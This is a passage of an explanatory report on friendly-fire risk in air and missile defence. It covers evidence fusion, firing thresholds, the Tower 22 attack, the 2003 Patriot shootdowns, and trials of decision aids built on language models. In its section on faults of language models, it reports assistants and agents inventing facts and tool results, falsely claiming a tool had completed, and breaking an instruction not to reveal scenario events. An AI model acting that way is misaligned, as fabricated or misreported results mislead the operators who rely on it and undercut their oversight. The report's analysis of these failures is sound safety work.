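In Peri's simulations with four imaginary targets, whether the Bayesian or the evidential program did better depended partly on how the weights were assigned. With one way of assigning them, the Bayesian program usually did better. With another, the two were equally accurate when their assumptions matched the data, and the evidential program was slightly better when they did not. Accurate assumptions about the sensors mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

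### A 2026 test on simulated aircraft

Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, applied evidential reasoning to the output of trained classifiers. They modelled an encounter with one other object from the viewpoint of a fighter aircraft. No public set of real combat tracks exists, so they simulated 500 flights for each of eight types of object, including bombers, airliners, helicopters and missiles. Each flight lasted 20 seconds. The program made a new judgement every second from the object's speed, height, acceleration, turn rate and radar reflection.

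Three classifiers classified each second of flight, and on their own they were right 81, 76 and 74 per cent of the time. The program left part of each classifier's weight undecided, in proportion to that classifier's error rate. It also had two joint categories, "bomber or airliner" and "military or civilian helicopter", for types that the classifiers kept confusing. When the classifiers disagreed over the two types in a joint category, the program moved the disputed weight to that category. It then carried the result into the next second.

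This method was right 88 per cent of the time, against 85 per cent with Dempster's rule. The number of wrong one-second judgements on bombers fell from 475 to 251. But an answer counted as correct if it included the true type, so "bomber or airliner" was correct for a bomber. Some of the gain may come from vaguer answers. A vague answer is better than a confident mistake, but a crew told "bomber or airliner" still has to work out which it is.

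The simulation may also have made some aircraft types too similar and others too easy to identify. Its bombers and airliners all flew at 75 to 105 metres a second, less than half an airliner's normal cruising speed, while its helicopters could reach 200 or more.

The program also sorted targets by intent into hostile, non-hostile and suspicious, and scored 93 per cent. Dempster's rule scored 85 per cent because it kept giving weight to old evidence after a target had changed its behaviour. The new program discards its history when the latest evidence contradicts that history strongly enough. A plain decision tree, which classified each second separately, also scored 93 per cent, but Bhutia and colleagues argue that their method gives the right answers with more confidence. They had labelled the flights as attacking or not with the same geometric rules that they fed to the decision tree, so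 the score mostly measures how well the program recovered those rules.

The program does not identify friends, because it received no IFF replies and had no friendly category. A friendly fighter turning towards the observer would fit its definition of "hostile". Its speed is promising, at about a hundredth of a second per judgement. In an air defence unit, it could supply the likely type of aircraft as one piece of evidence for a check that gets its information about friends from other sources.

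### When the evidence is strong enough to fire

Let p be the probability that the track is a friend, F the loss if the unit shoots a friend, and L the loss if an attacker gets through. Firing has an expected loss of p × F. Holding has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. Firing is the better choice only when the first is smaller, which rearranges to:

**p/(1 − p) < L/F**

The left side is the number of friends per attacker among tracks that look like this one. The rule assumes the crew has only one chance to fire. If they can safely wait ten seconds and look again, the loss from holding is less than L.

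Suppose there are 4,000 friendly flights for each attacker, roughly the ratio during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Suppose also, using invented figures, that one per cent of friendly aircraft fail to reply to IFF, that attackers never reply, and that the track's speed and descent are 200 times more likely for a missile than for a friendly aircraft.

| Evidence so far | Friends per attacker |
|---|---|
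| None | 4,000 |
| No IFF reply | 40 |
| No IFF reply, and flight data typical of a missile | 0.2 |

After the IFF check alone, the odds are still 40 to 1 that the silent track is a friend, even though 99 per cent of friends reply. The flight data cut those odds to 0.2 to 1, a one-in-six chance. The unit should fire if the two losses are equal (L/F = 1), but hold if losing a friend is ten times as bad (L/F = 0.1).

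Sensors can't supply F and L. Ralston leaves them largely to commanders' judgement, based on factors such as what the attacker is carrying, what it might hit and the political consequences of killing friendly forces. In the system that Bodenmüller describes, operators partly decide whether to fire before a track appears, because they prepare several tables of losses in advance. The program switches between these tables when peace gives way to tension or a target enters a self-defence zone.

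A cautious table can rule out firing. In Ralston's main example, nine in ten unknown aircraft are friends, and with his assumed losses the evidence has to favour an enemy by 81 to 1 before the program declares a track hostile. Only two of the 54 combinations of sensor results are that strong, so the program declares 13 per cent of enemies hostile. It puts another 65 per cent in a weaker category, "unknown-assume enemy", which normally doesn't permit an immediate shot. If 99 in 100 unknown aircraft are friends, the evidence has to reach 891 to 1, but the strongest combination reaches only 270 to 1, so the program never declares anything hostile.

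### The local ratio

Ralston specifies the ratio of friends to enemies "at the specific time and place" of the decision. A campaign average combines quiet nights with missile raids, but the crew is deciding during only one of these. Using the average instead of the ratio at that moment can reverse the answer, as these invented cases show.

During a raid, after commanders have ordered friendly aircraft out of the area, there might be four friends per attacker. The odds that a silent track with a missile's flight data is a friend are then only 0.0002 to 1, and the unit should fire even if F is a thousand times L. On a quiet afternoon, when a large friendly formation is flying home, there might be 40,000 friends per attacker. A track with the same readings is then twice as likely to be a friend as an attacker, and the unit should hold even if F and L are equal.

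Local estimates can also be wrong. The figure of four friends per attacker depends on every pilot having heard the order to leave, and a pilot with a dead radio may not have. If a report of a missile launch has already lowered the starting ratio, the program must not count that report again as evidence against the track.

### Evidence that fails together

Multiplying the evidence works only if the sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose two checks each miss 1 per cent of friends. If their failures are independent, both miss the same friend once in 10,000 cases, and confirming a rate that low would take tens of thousands of trials. If every miss comes from a fault in a data link they share, they fail together and miss one friend in 100, so the second check adds nothing. Even if the link causes only half of each check's misses, both miss about one friend in 200, fifty times the rate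 for independent checks.

The worked example has the same problem, because it assumed that 1 per cent of friends fail to reply. If the battery's own interrogator has broken, the battery gets no reply from any friend, so a missing reply is not evidence that the aircraft is hostile. The ratio starts at 4,000 to 1 and the flight data reduce it only to 20 to 1, so the unit should hold even if the losses are equal. A program that doesn't account for the fault will calculate 0.2 to 1 and may recommend firing.

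Damage to the aircraft can have a similar effect. A jet with no electrical power may be silent and descending fast towards the nearest runway. Missile-like flight would then be more common among silent friends than among friends in general. If the flight data are only 20 times more likely from a missile than from a silent friend, the final ratio is 2 to 1 in favour of a friend.

Extra sources are valuable when they are independent. Ralston added three mediocre ones to his original four: compliance with airspace rules, point of origin and observed hostile acts. With the four-source and seven-source systems both set to catch half of all enemies, the share of friends declared hostile fell from about 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. He assumed that none of the seven sources shared a cause of failure, but noted that this may not be true of a command network, which can pass on the results of someone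 else's IFF check. The frigate *Hessen*'s evidence against the American Reaper may also have had a single cause.

### Where "unknown" belongs

The decision rule has a single threshold, but an aid can use two, one for firing and one for calling the track a friend, with "unknown" in between. A wider middle band means fewer wrong answers but more "unknown" ones. Ralston tested a requirement that the program mislabel no more than 1 per cent of friends and 1 per cent of enemies. The program could meet this limit with mediocre sensors, but it then gave no identification in a large fraction of cases. In the NATO method, the program falls back on fixed rules when the options' expected losses are too close to choose between them.

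The aid should also show which question remains open, because the next step depends on it. The next step for "target unknown" is another IFF attempt or a look through a camera, while for "airspace unknown" it is a radio message to the helicopter's base or the use of a different launcher whose missile would take another route.

The same calculation covers bystanders. Suppose the drone is certainly hostile, there is a 5 per cent chance that the medical helicopter is in the corridor, and a missile passing that close would hit it one time in five. The chance of killing the crew is then 1 per cent. If F is ten times L, the expected loss from firing is a tenth of L, so under the rule the unit should fire. If someone then confirms that the helicopter is there, the expected loss rises to twice L and the unit should hold. A commander may reasonably refuse to fire even at a 1 per cent risk to a medical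 crew, which would mean that F was set too low.

### Wrongly holding fire, and Tower 22

A false hold can kill as many people as a false clear. An aid that answers "hold" whenever it is unsure will have a good record on friendly fire, but it may leave the base it protects open to attack. In the worked example, firing at all of 600 tracks with the same readings would shoot down about 100 friends, while holding fire on all of them would let about 500 attackers through.

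The drone attack on Tower 22 on 28 January 2024 may not be a case of this, though at first it looked like a clear one. The next day, Baldor and Madhani cited two anonymous officials for preliminary reports that the drone had been mistaken for a friend. The Spokesman-Review later carried different preliminary findings, that the drone had probably flown too low for anyone to detect. The base also had no weapons that could destroy a drone, only electronic equipment to disable or divert one.

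The Army's investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained with more than half of its 4,500 pages withheld, doesn't fully support either version. At 5:30 a.m. the crew in the operations centre was watching an American drone finish its flight. A minute later the radar screen showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew kept watching the friendly drone and kept their camera on it. The explosion at 5:35 killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70 people. Crew members said they had not seen the attacker on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter.

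The investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". The crew never checked the attacking aircraft, so they don't appear to have mistaken it for a friend. The friendly drone mattered because they were watching it, and the attackers may have timed their strike for that moment. Strictly, Tower 22 was a missing check rather than a false "hold", although the people on the base were just as exposed. The Post's account describes people watching screens, with radars that could not classify an object as a drone, and mentions no automated aid recommending whether to fire.

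An aid could have helped by ensuring that no track stayed on the screen unassessed. It could also have used the local ratio of hostile to friendly objects. About 90 minutes before the strike, the base received a report that militias were openly discussing an attack on American forces in the area, which made any unknown object more likely to be hostile.

Even with better identification, the crew would have had no missile to fire. Months earlier, the Army's regional command had turned down the base's requests for a better radar and a system that could shoot down drones. But the crew could have told everyone to take cover, which required much less certainty than firing. If a needless alarm does a thousandth of the harm that a timely one prevents, the same rule means sounding the alarm unless the odds that the object is a friend are greater than 1,000 to 1.

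## Systems built and tested, from rule-based aids to language models

The older automation in Patriot and Aegis is in service, but most of the newer AI tools exist only in trials, simulations or design studies. Few of these newer tools check where friendly forces are.

### A student design from 2020

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020) describes an early decision aid that checks for friendly forces, designed and simulated for master's degrees at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university. The design splits an engagement into 17 steps, from collecting radar data to authorising a second shot. The check is a step called "Assess Blue Proximity" (blue is the military colour for friendly forces). The aid requests the location and status of known friendly forces over the network, and it issues orders only after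 it has deconflicted the area.

The team scored the risk of automating this step at 21 out of 25, because wrong information could be catastrophic for friendly forces. Only the choice of attack scored higher, at 22. They therefore set both steps to level 3 on a ten-level scale of automation. At that level, the aid offers options and a person decides.

This arrangement was too slow in the simulation. Against a missile that left 9.72 minutes to respond, the defence failed in all 1,000 runs because the missile always struck while the attack was still being chosen. The team then raised the automation of six steps, including the friendly-force check, to level 6 or above. At level 6, the aid acts unless a person vetoes it in time. With these changes, the defence succeeded in all 1,000 runs. Against a faster missile that left 1.51 minutes, a fully automatic version succeeded in 835 of 1,000 runs.

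These results depend heavily on an assumption about human speed. The team had no measurements of how long people take for each manual step, so they divided the 58.65 minutes that a distant drone would allow by 17, which gave about 3.4 minutes. They divided 1.51 minutes the same way to get about five seconds for an automatic step. People who need more than three minutes for every step are bound to be too slow against a fast missile. The team also measured only time, so the simulation couldn't show whether the aid would find a friendly helicopter in the missile's path.

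The design listed the location of friendly forces as known and only their readiness as unknown. The fighter pilots who shot down the Black Hawks over Iraq did not know where friendly forces were. The aid could also reach friendly forces only through the network, and the team left network failures for later work.

### IBCS, a network in service

The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) connects radars and launchers that used to work as separate batteries. It combines data from several radars into one set of tracks, and soldiers in its operations centres control the engagements. The Army approved full-rate production in April 2023. IBCS is part of a wider Army effort, described by Jones and colleagues, to join sensors, launchers, missiles and control systems through standard interfaces.

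A combined picture makes aircraft easier to identify, but it can also spread a wrong label to every crew. When the radar and the launcher are far apart, the crew has to check for friendly aircraft between the launcher and the target, in airspace that may be far from the radar that found the target. IBCS can supply tracks for that check, but they won't include a friendly aircraft that no radar sees and that sends no report.

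### ASTARTE and the shared airspace

ASTARTE, a project of the US military research agency DARPA, deals more directly with friendly forces in a weapon's path. DARPA's *Real-time Airspace Awareness and De-confliction for Future Battles* (2020) announced it as a response to skies increasingly crowded with drones, aircraft, shells and missiles. Airforce Technology's *DARPA looks to AI algorithms to de-conflict airspace* gives its scope as 100 by 100 kilometres above an army division, from the ground to 18,000 feet (about 5,500 metres). Forces usually keep this airspace safe with fixed corridors and spoken requests, a form of coordination that DARPA's Paul Zablocky called "slow and inexact".

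In late 2022 the ASTARTE project demonstrated its route-planning software in a simulated battle at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. DARPA (2023) reported that the software kept friendly missiles, artillery fire, and crewed and uncrewed aircraft out of each other's way while avoiding enemy fire. Air Force Reserve Command describes a joint experiment in which ASTARTE provided a live picture of the airspace over an army division.

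ASTARTE plans safe paths. It doesn't determine whether an unknown track is friendly, and the order to fire is a separate decision. An air defence unit could use it to choose a launcher whose missile would miss the medical helicopter, if ASTARTE had the helicopter's position.

### The DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of short trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). According to DefenseScoop, each trial covered one part of a model that divides command and control into 52 decisions. Software teams watched military crews do the task unaided, built tools for it, and then compared crews with and without the tools.

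The second trial covered the choice of weapon for an already identified target. The tools answered in under ten seconds, with error rates similar to people's. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that only 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, but that a single change to an algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. Such a change is easier to make after a trial than during a battle.

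The volume of output is another difficulty. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 30 per cent of those were invalid, a crew would have to find and reject about 90 for each problem.

The third trial involved whole plans of action, such as ways to attack a distant target or move aircraft to another base. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports these results:

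| | People alone | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Viable and tactically valid plans | 48% | 97% for the best tool |
| Unusable plans | 52% | 3% for the best tool |

This is a large improvement, though Henley gives a validity score only for the best of the seven teams. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. They hadn't fully integrated weather into the simulation, so people added its effects by hand.

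People made the final decisions in the DASH trials. The tools in the third trial accounted for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. Neither announcement mentions a check for friendly forces in a weapon's path, so a "valid" plan may still need one.

### How a language model could run the check

When an officer selects a track, such as the drone 12 kilometres north of the battery, a program could look up the weapons control status and the rules on firing near friendly aircraft. A language model would use these to write queries for the IFF interrogator, Link 16, the flight schedule and the other sources. Ordinary code would send the queries and record which sources answered, and when. The code would withhold "clear" until every source that the rules require had replied. If the neighbouring battery didn't answer, the output would be "unknown", along with the name of the missing source.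 The officer would then decide whether to fire.

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues built a system with several of these parts, which they describe in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026). It controlled drones, ground vehicles and robots at a simulated military checkpoint with four gates, so it was not an air defence system.

When a command arrives, such as a report of an unknown vehicle at the west gate, the program compares its wording with 30 written rules and picks the three closest matches. It gives a language model these rules, the command, and the current position and status of each device. The model has to reply with a list of devices and actions in a fixed format. A second copy of the same model, with different instructions, then checks whether the plan follows the rules. If the plan passes, the software sends the orders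 without asking a person again. The second copy later checks whether the devices did what the plan required.

Some of the 30 rules would suit air defence. One requires the system to identify unknown vehicles or people before escalating, and another requires it to keep watching if their intent is ambiguous. No rule requires it to request the positions of friendly forces before using a weapon. The prompt lists the system's own devices but not other friendly forces, such as a passing patrol.

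Solanki and colleagues tested four small models on an ordinary desktop processor, giving each ten commands. The smallest, Gemma-2B, succeeded every time and took an average of 4.17 seconds from command to confirmed completion. LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded in 80 per cent of cases as scored by the judging model, but in 70 per cent when success required following every rule and completing every required action. Qwen-2.5-7B scored zero in three of the five kinds of scenario, including the one that tested whether it would refuse an order that broke the rules.

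Ten commands are too few to establish that Gemma-2B is reliable. A system that failed one time in ten would pass all ten about 35 per cent of the time. The judge is also less independent than a second person would be, because if the model misunderstands a rule when it writes the plan, it may misunderstand it again when it checks the plan.

Retrieving rules by similar wording is a particular risk for a friendly-force check. Suppose the command is "Engage the hostile drone north of the base". The rule "Engage a hostile drone that approaches the base" shares five of the ten different words in the pair, for an overlap score of 0.5. The rule "Ask for friendly positions before any launch" shares none and scores zero. With only three places available, this second rule, which matters most, might never reach the model. A program should put it into every prompt or, better, enforce it in ordinary code.

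In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026), three Brazilian fighter pilots rated answers that language models generated from an air combat manual. The average ratings were between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5, and the main weakness was the relevance of the retrieved text.

Speed depends on the hardware and the question. In a separate test by Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026), an offline system matched human image analysts' score of 8 out of 10 on questions about a military manual. It took 7.1 minutes, while the analysts averaged 26.5. At about 43 seconds per question, the system is fast enough for planning, but one answer would take up most of the minute available against the cruise missile in the earlier example. In such a case, the program would have to look up the rules before the missile appeared.

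### Assigning interceptors without a friendly-force check

Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, used the language model GPT-4o-mini for a different task, deciding which interceptor should pursue which target. Their simulation at the German Aerospace Center had ten interceptors defending three sites against ten incoming targets.

The prompt contained the distance and closing speed between each interceptor and each target, the time until each target reached a site, the threat levels, the priority of each site, and the previous assignment. The only friendly positions that affected these numbers were those of the interceptors and the three sites. The prompt did not include friendly aircraft, troops or evidence of identity, because the simulation assumed that every target was hostile.

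The model also couldn't hold fire, because its instructions required it to give every interceptor exactly one target. The program applied the model's answer without a person's approval. It did check the answer's format, and it switched to a conventional algorithm after repeated errors. But it also changed any out-of-range target number to the nearest permitted one. If the model had named target 12 when there were only ten, the program would presumably have sent the interceptor after target 10, and a clear error would have looked like an ordinary order.

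All ten targets were destroyed before reaching the sites, and each decision took one or two seconds. Conventional algorithms performed about as well in the same scenario.

Leaving friendly forces out would be reasonable if another program checked for them. That program would have to run before and after each assignment, because a new pairing of interceptor and target creates a new flight path. Language models can take the positions of nearby aircraft as input. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026), the prompt describes a small drone's situation and the aircraft around it, and the model recommends an action to keep them apart.

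### The CAE and Dstl experiment

Few experiments have tested how such an assistant affects the person using it. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports one, conducted for the simulation company CAE and Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Participants protected a sensitive site, which is a different task from air defence. They used a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle to investigate and resolve threats such as intruders and false alarms.

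The assistant linked three OpenAI models, all since superseded. The first, o1, took about two minutes at the start to write an overall plan from the mission's goals, the available units, the rules, a list of threats and US Army manuals. The second, o1-mini, read the log of events and suggested the next step within about ten seconds. The third, GPT-4o, answered the participant's questions using the other two models' output. The assistant had no data on where units or threats were. Participants gave all the orders and could ignore its advice.

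Ten CAE employees with no military experience took part. Each completed four ten-minute sessions, with and without the assistant, at low and high demand. The low-demand sessions had five threats, one after another, and the high-demand sessions had 14, some at the same time.

| Average result | Low demand, no AI | Low demand, with AI | High demand, no AI | High demand, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
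| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Time to first investigation | 40.7 s | 47.5 s | 73.3 s | 73.1 s |
| Time from investigation to resolution | 69.1 s | 89.6 s | 64.1 s | 50.6 s |
| Reported workload (out of 100) | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |

The assistant did not measurably improve performance. The only statistically significant difference in these results was that, under high demand, participants investigated fewer threats with it, about nine of 14 compared with nearly 12 without it. Eye tracking suggests that reading distracted them, since they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text and correspondingly less watching the simulation. They asked it something complex only about once per session. At Tower 22, the crew failed to assess an approaching aircraft while they watched another one, and an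 assistant that requires a lot of reading could cause the same kind of lapse.

Most of the advice seemed credible to the researchers, but some was invented. The assistant placed the site's main entrance on the north side, where there was water, though at other times it answered that it didn't have this information. When a participant asked whether more armed units could help, it answered that additional ones were available, although its prompt listed only one.

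It also sometimes revealed future events in the scenario when participants asked, although the researchers had told it not to. Newer models seemed to follow this instruction better.

A test with ten beginners, a simple task and a rough interface can't show whether trained crews would benefit from a better assistant. Price and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been too easy for advice to help. The results still support measuring the whole team's performance, since an assistant can give mostly sensible advice and leave its user worse off.

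### Birds, civilian drones and disguised intruders

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026), a simulation study from the Rochester Institute of Technology, used newer models. Four defending drones protected an area against intruders, and language models chose the tasks for both sides. In one set of tests, the researchers added a bird and two civilian drones to four intruders. The defenders' models received each object's picture, position and velocity. A defender that collided with any object was lost.

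The stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, lost no defenders to birds or civilian drones. As the team's commander, it sent a defender after one of them in only 2 of the 361 decisions where one was visible. The cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ran three teams, and each lost three to five of its 20 defenders over five games. Civilian drones accounted for 11 of the 12 losses. When the cheaper model was allowed to rule out objects as targets, it ruled out civilian drones in only 3 per cent of its answers.

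The stronger model was much easier to fool when the researchers presented the intruders as drones built from stuffed birds. As commander, it left them without a pursuer in 61 per cent of its decisions, up from 16 per cent. In a second team, where each defender had its own copy of the model, the share of answers ruling out the intruders rose from 1 to 59 per cent. Together, the two teams destroyed six of 40 intruders, down from 34. The models sometimes gave up the chase even when a disguised intruder flew faster than any bird in the simulation could, although they had its velocity.

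Adding a one-sentence warning that intruders might be disguised as birds cut the stronger model's figures to 25 per cent as commander and zero in the other team. The cheaper model still often ignored the disguised intruders. The warning worked for the stronger model because the researchers already knew the trick, but defenders would not know a new disguise in advance.

These tests are weak evidence about avoiding fratricide, because every defender always knew its teammates' exact positions. The researchers also paused the game while the models worked, for a median of 2.0 seconds with the cheaper model and 5.7 seconds with the stronger one. In 5.7 seconds, a cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second would cover 1.4 kilometres. The pictures were reference photographs rather than views from a drone's camera, so recognition would probably be harder in real use.

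Set side by side, the systems differ most in what they know about friendly forces:

| System | Stage | What it knows about friendly forces | Who gives the final order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Postgraduate School aid | Simulation | Location and status, on request | A person at first; the aid in the fastest version |
| IBCS | In service | Tracks shared across the network | Soldiers |
| ASTARTE | Demonstrations | Paths of friendly aircraft, missiles and shells | Outside its task |
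| DASH tools | Trials | No check described | People |
| Checkpoint system | Simulation | Its own devices only | The software, after a second model approves |
| Interceptor assignment | Simulation | Interceptors and defended sites only | The software |
| CAE and Dstl assistant | Experiment with ten people | A list of units, without positions | The participant |
| Perimeter defence | Simulation | Exact positions of teammates | The software |

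### Faults particular to language models

A fixed rule that receives no data may stop or return an error, but a language model can produce a plausible answer instead. If the ground-position database fails, for example, the model might report that the nearest patrol is 9 kilometres away. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) measured how often this happens in AI agents, which are language models that can call other programs (tools). After a tool failed, the agents stated a value they had never received, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt.

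The rate of dishonest answers depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply signalled the failure. When it did, agents reported the failure honestly. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state the agent could report also cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten. These experimental results support keeping "searched, none found" separate from "did not answer". If a source failed without warning in one check out of 100, then at the measured rates between 1 and 2.5 checks in every 1,000 would contain invented information. Jamming could raise that figure sharply by cutting off several sources at once.

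A model can invent the reply to its own request. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a test in which Llama 4 Maverick, while trying to fix a program, called a tool and then wrote the tool's result itself, repeating that the tool had completed. An officer who read such a message might think a database query had succeeded, so the evidence has to come from the database's own record of the query.

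*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that a second model could reduce these fabrications by checking the agent's claims against the tools' actual output. This is a better check than asking another model whether the answer sounds right.

Skipped queries are harder to notice because they produce no error. A model might find no friend on Link 16 and never query the ground-position database. The perimeter-defence study found a similar omission. When the cheaper model commanded the team, it could send defenders to search for unseen intruders, but it did so in only 16 of 39,077 assigned tasks. Intruders went unseen for 59 per cent of their active time, compared with 41 per cent in the best-performing team, whose defenders divided the tasks by auction.

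A prompt that says "always check for friendly forces" may not prevent this, since the CAE and Dstl assistant broke an explicit instruction. Code can compare the required queries with those sent and block a "clear" result if any are missing.

The third fault is a summary that reads well but leaves out a gap or a disagreement. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, sets a useful standard. If a necessary tool fails, the agent should report the failure or label the parts of its answer that it can't verify. If sources conflict, it should report the conflict. An agent fails the test if it works around a broken tool and presents the result as complete, even if it invents nothing.

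Turning numbers into words can also hide how old a position report is. The drone-deconfliction prompt in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* uses phrases such as "very safe", which a program derives from numerical values. In a friendly-force check, "very safe" could describe a helicopter reported 15 kilometres away, whether the report is two seconds or ten minutes old.

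An explanation may not match the decision it accompanies. Autenrieb and Ostermann print a sample answer with a note about reassigning interceptors 4 and 8, but its target list is the same as the previous assignment in their sample prompt. The sample may be only an illustration. In a real engagement, an officer who read only the note would believe that two interceptors had changed course when neither had.

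## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of an automated friendly-force check occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three aircrew. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. Patriot's computer sorted tracks by fixed criteria, such as flight path and IFF replies, rather than with a language model or trained classifier. In both shootdowns, the crew's screen showed the jet as an incoming missile.

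### How Patriot came to fire automatically

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to a system called Safeguard. The United States briefly deployed Safeguard in the 1970s to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly. Commanders in a nuclear war would also have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot inherited Safeguard's logic but works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Hawley mainly criticises the automatic mode for being nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the computer's next step.

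When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles because the engagements were too short for people to control every step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was confident in the system after the war and kept relying on the automatic mode. More warnings came from exercises. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000, and that crews made simulated attacks on friendly forces in another in April 2002.

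In 2003 Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence department, says the batteries were in Iraq and Kuwait to stop ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. A friendly jet should therefore have been safe unless a crew or the computer misidentified it as a missile.

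### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London), two Royal Air Force Tornados were flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 5,500 metres, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They interrogated the track by IFF, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

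The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. One criterion was the lack of an IFF reply, so a crew that treated the missing reply as separate evidence for the computer's label would have counted it twice.

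The crew had few other sources of information. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, the unencrypted IFF signal, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's interrogator. The codes would have helped only if the fault in the Tornado's transponder had left Mode 1 working. Battalion headquarters had a wider view of the airspace, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by a radio relay through a nearby battery.

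The crew could also have waited, and the inquiry concluded that the computer would then probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. Checking the track against the published return procedure would have given them another reason to hesitate, because the Tornado was keeping to the correct speeds and heights. However, the procedure was flawed because it did not account for where the batteries were or where their missiles would fly.

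How much of this the crew could have done depends on how long they had, and the accounts disagree. The inquiry gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different things, such as the time since the symbol first appeared and the time left for the final decision. The crew might have been able to call through the neighbouring battery in a minute, but almost certainly not in ten seconds.

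The accounts also differ on how much the transponder contributed to the shootdown. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that a transponder failure led Patriot to misidentify the jet and that the crew were not negligent. The British inquiry agreed that the transponder had a fault and that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown. But it listed the fault as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and its crew. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

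Earlier press accounts put more of the blame on the aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* repeated reports that the Tornado had missed the safe zone for returning aircraft and that its transponder could not communicate with the air defence system. According to other reports, the crew had failed to switch the transponder on. The inquiry is better evidence because its members had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and witness statements from both countries. They found that the Mode 4 equipment had passed a check before the engines started and that the navigator had not turned it off.

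The inquiry considered a power failure the most likely explanation, though it could not prove this. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder had replied to any signal during the mission, so it may not have been working for hours. There was a procedure for returning without IFF, but the Tornado's crew could use it only if they knew about the fault.

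### The F-16

On 24 March an American F-16 was flying about 50 kilometres south of Najaf, in Iraq, when a Patriot radar locked onto it. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the battery's radar. Nobody was hurt, according to the news agency AP.

The Patriot system had misidentified the jet. Government Executive reported that the crew had left the system on automatic so they could take cover. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the battery was preparing to fire. If so, the pilot's attack on the friendly battery may have saved his life.

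The pilot also had to check for friendly forces, and his check failed too. The Defense Science Board states that he believed the battery was an enemy missile system. A pilot can tell from a radar lock that someone is aiming at the aircraft, but not whose side they are on. The website Trench Art quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who found that other pilots in this position asked AWACS controllers to get the Patriot crew to break the lock. It is unclear whether this pilot had time to call. He was flying the day after the Tornado shootdown, and many allied pilots feared Patriot more than Iraq's own missiles. One F-16 pilot was openly pleased that the battery had lost its radar.

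### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted each target checked again before a launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby. The computer could then select a target but could not launch a missile until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

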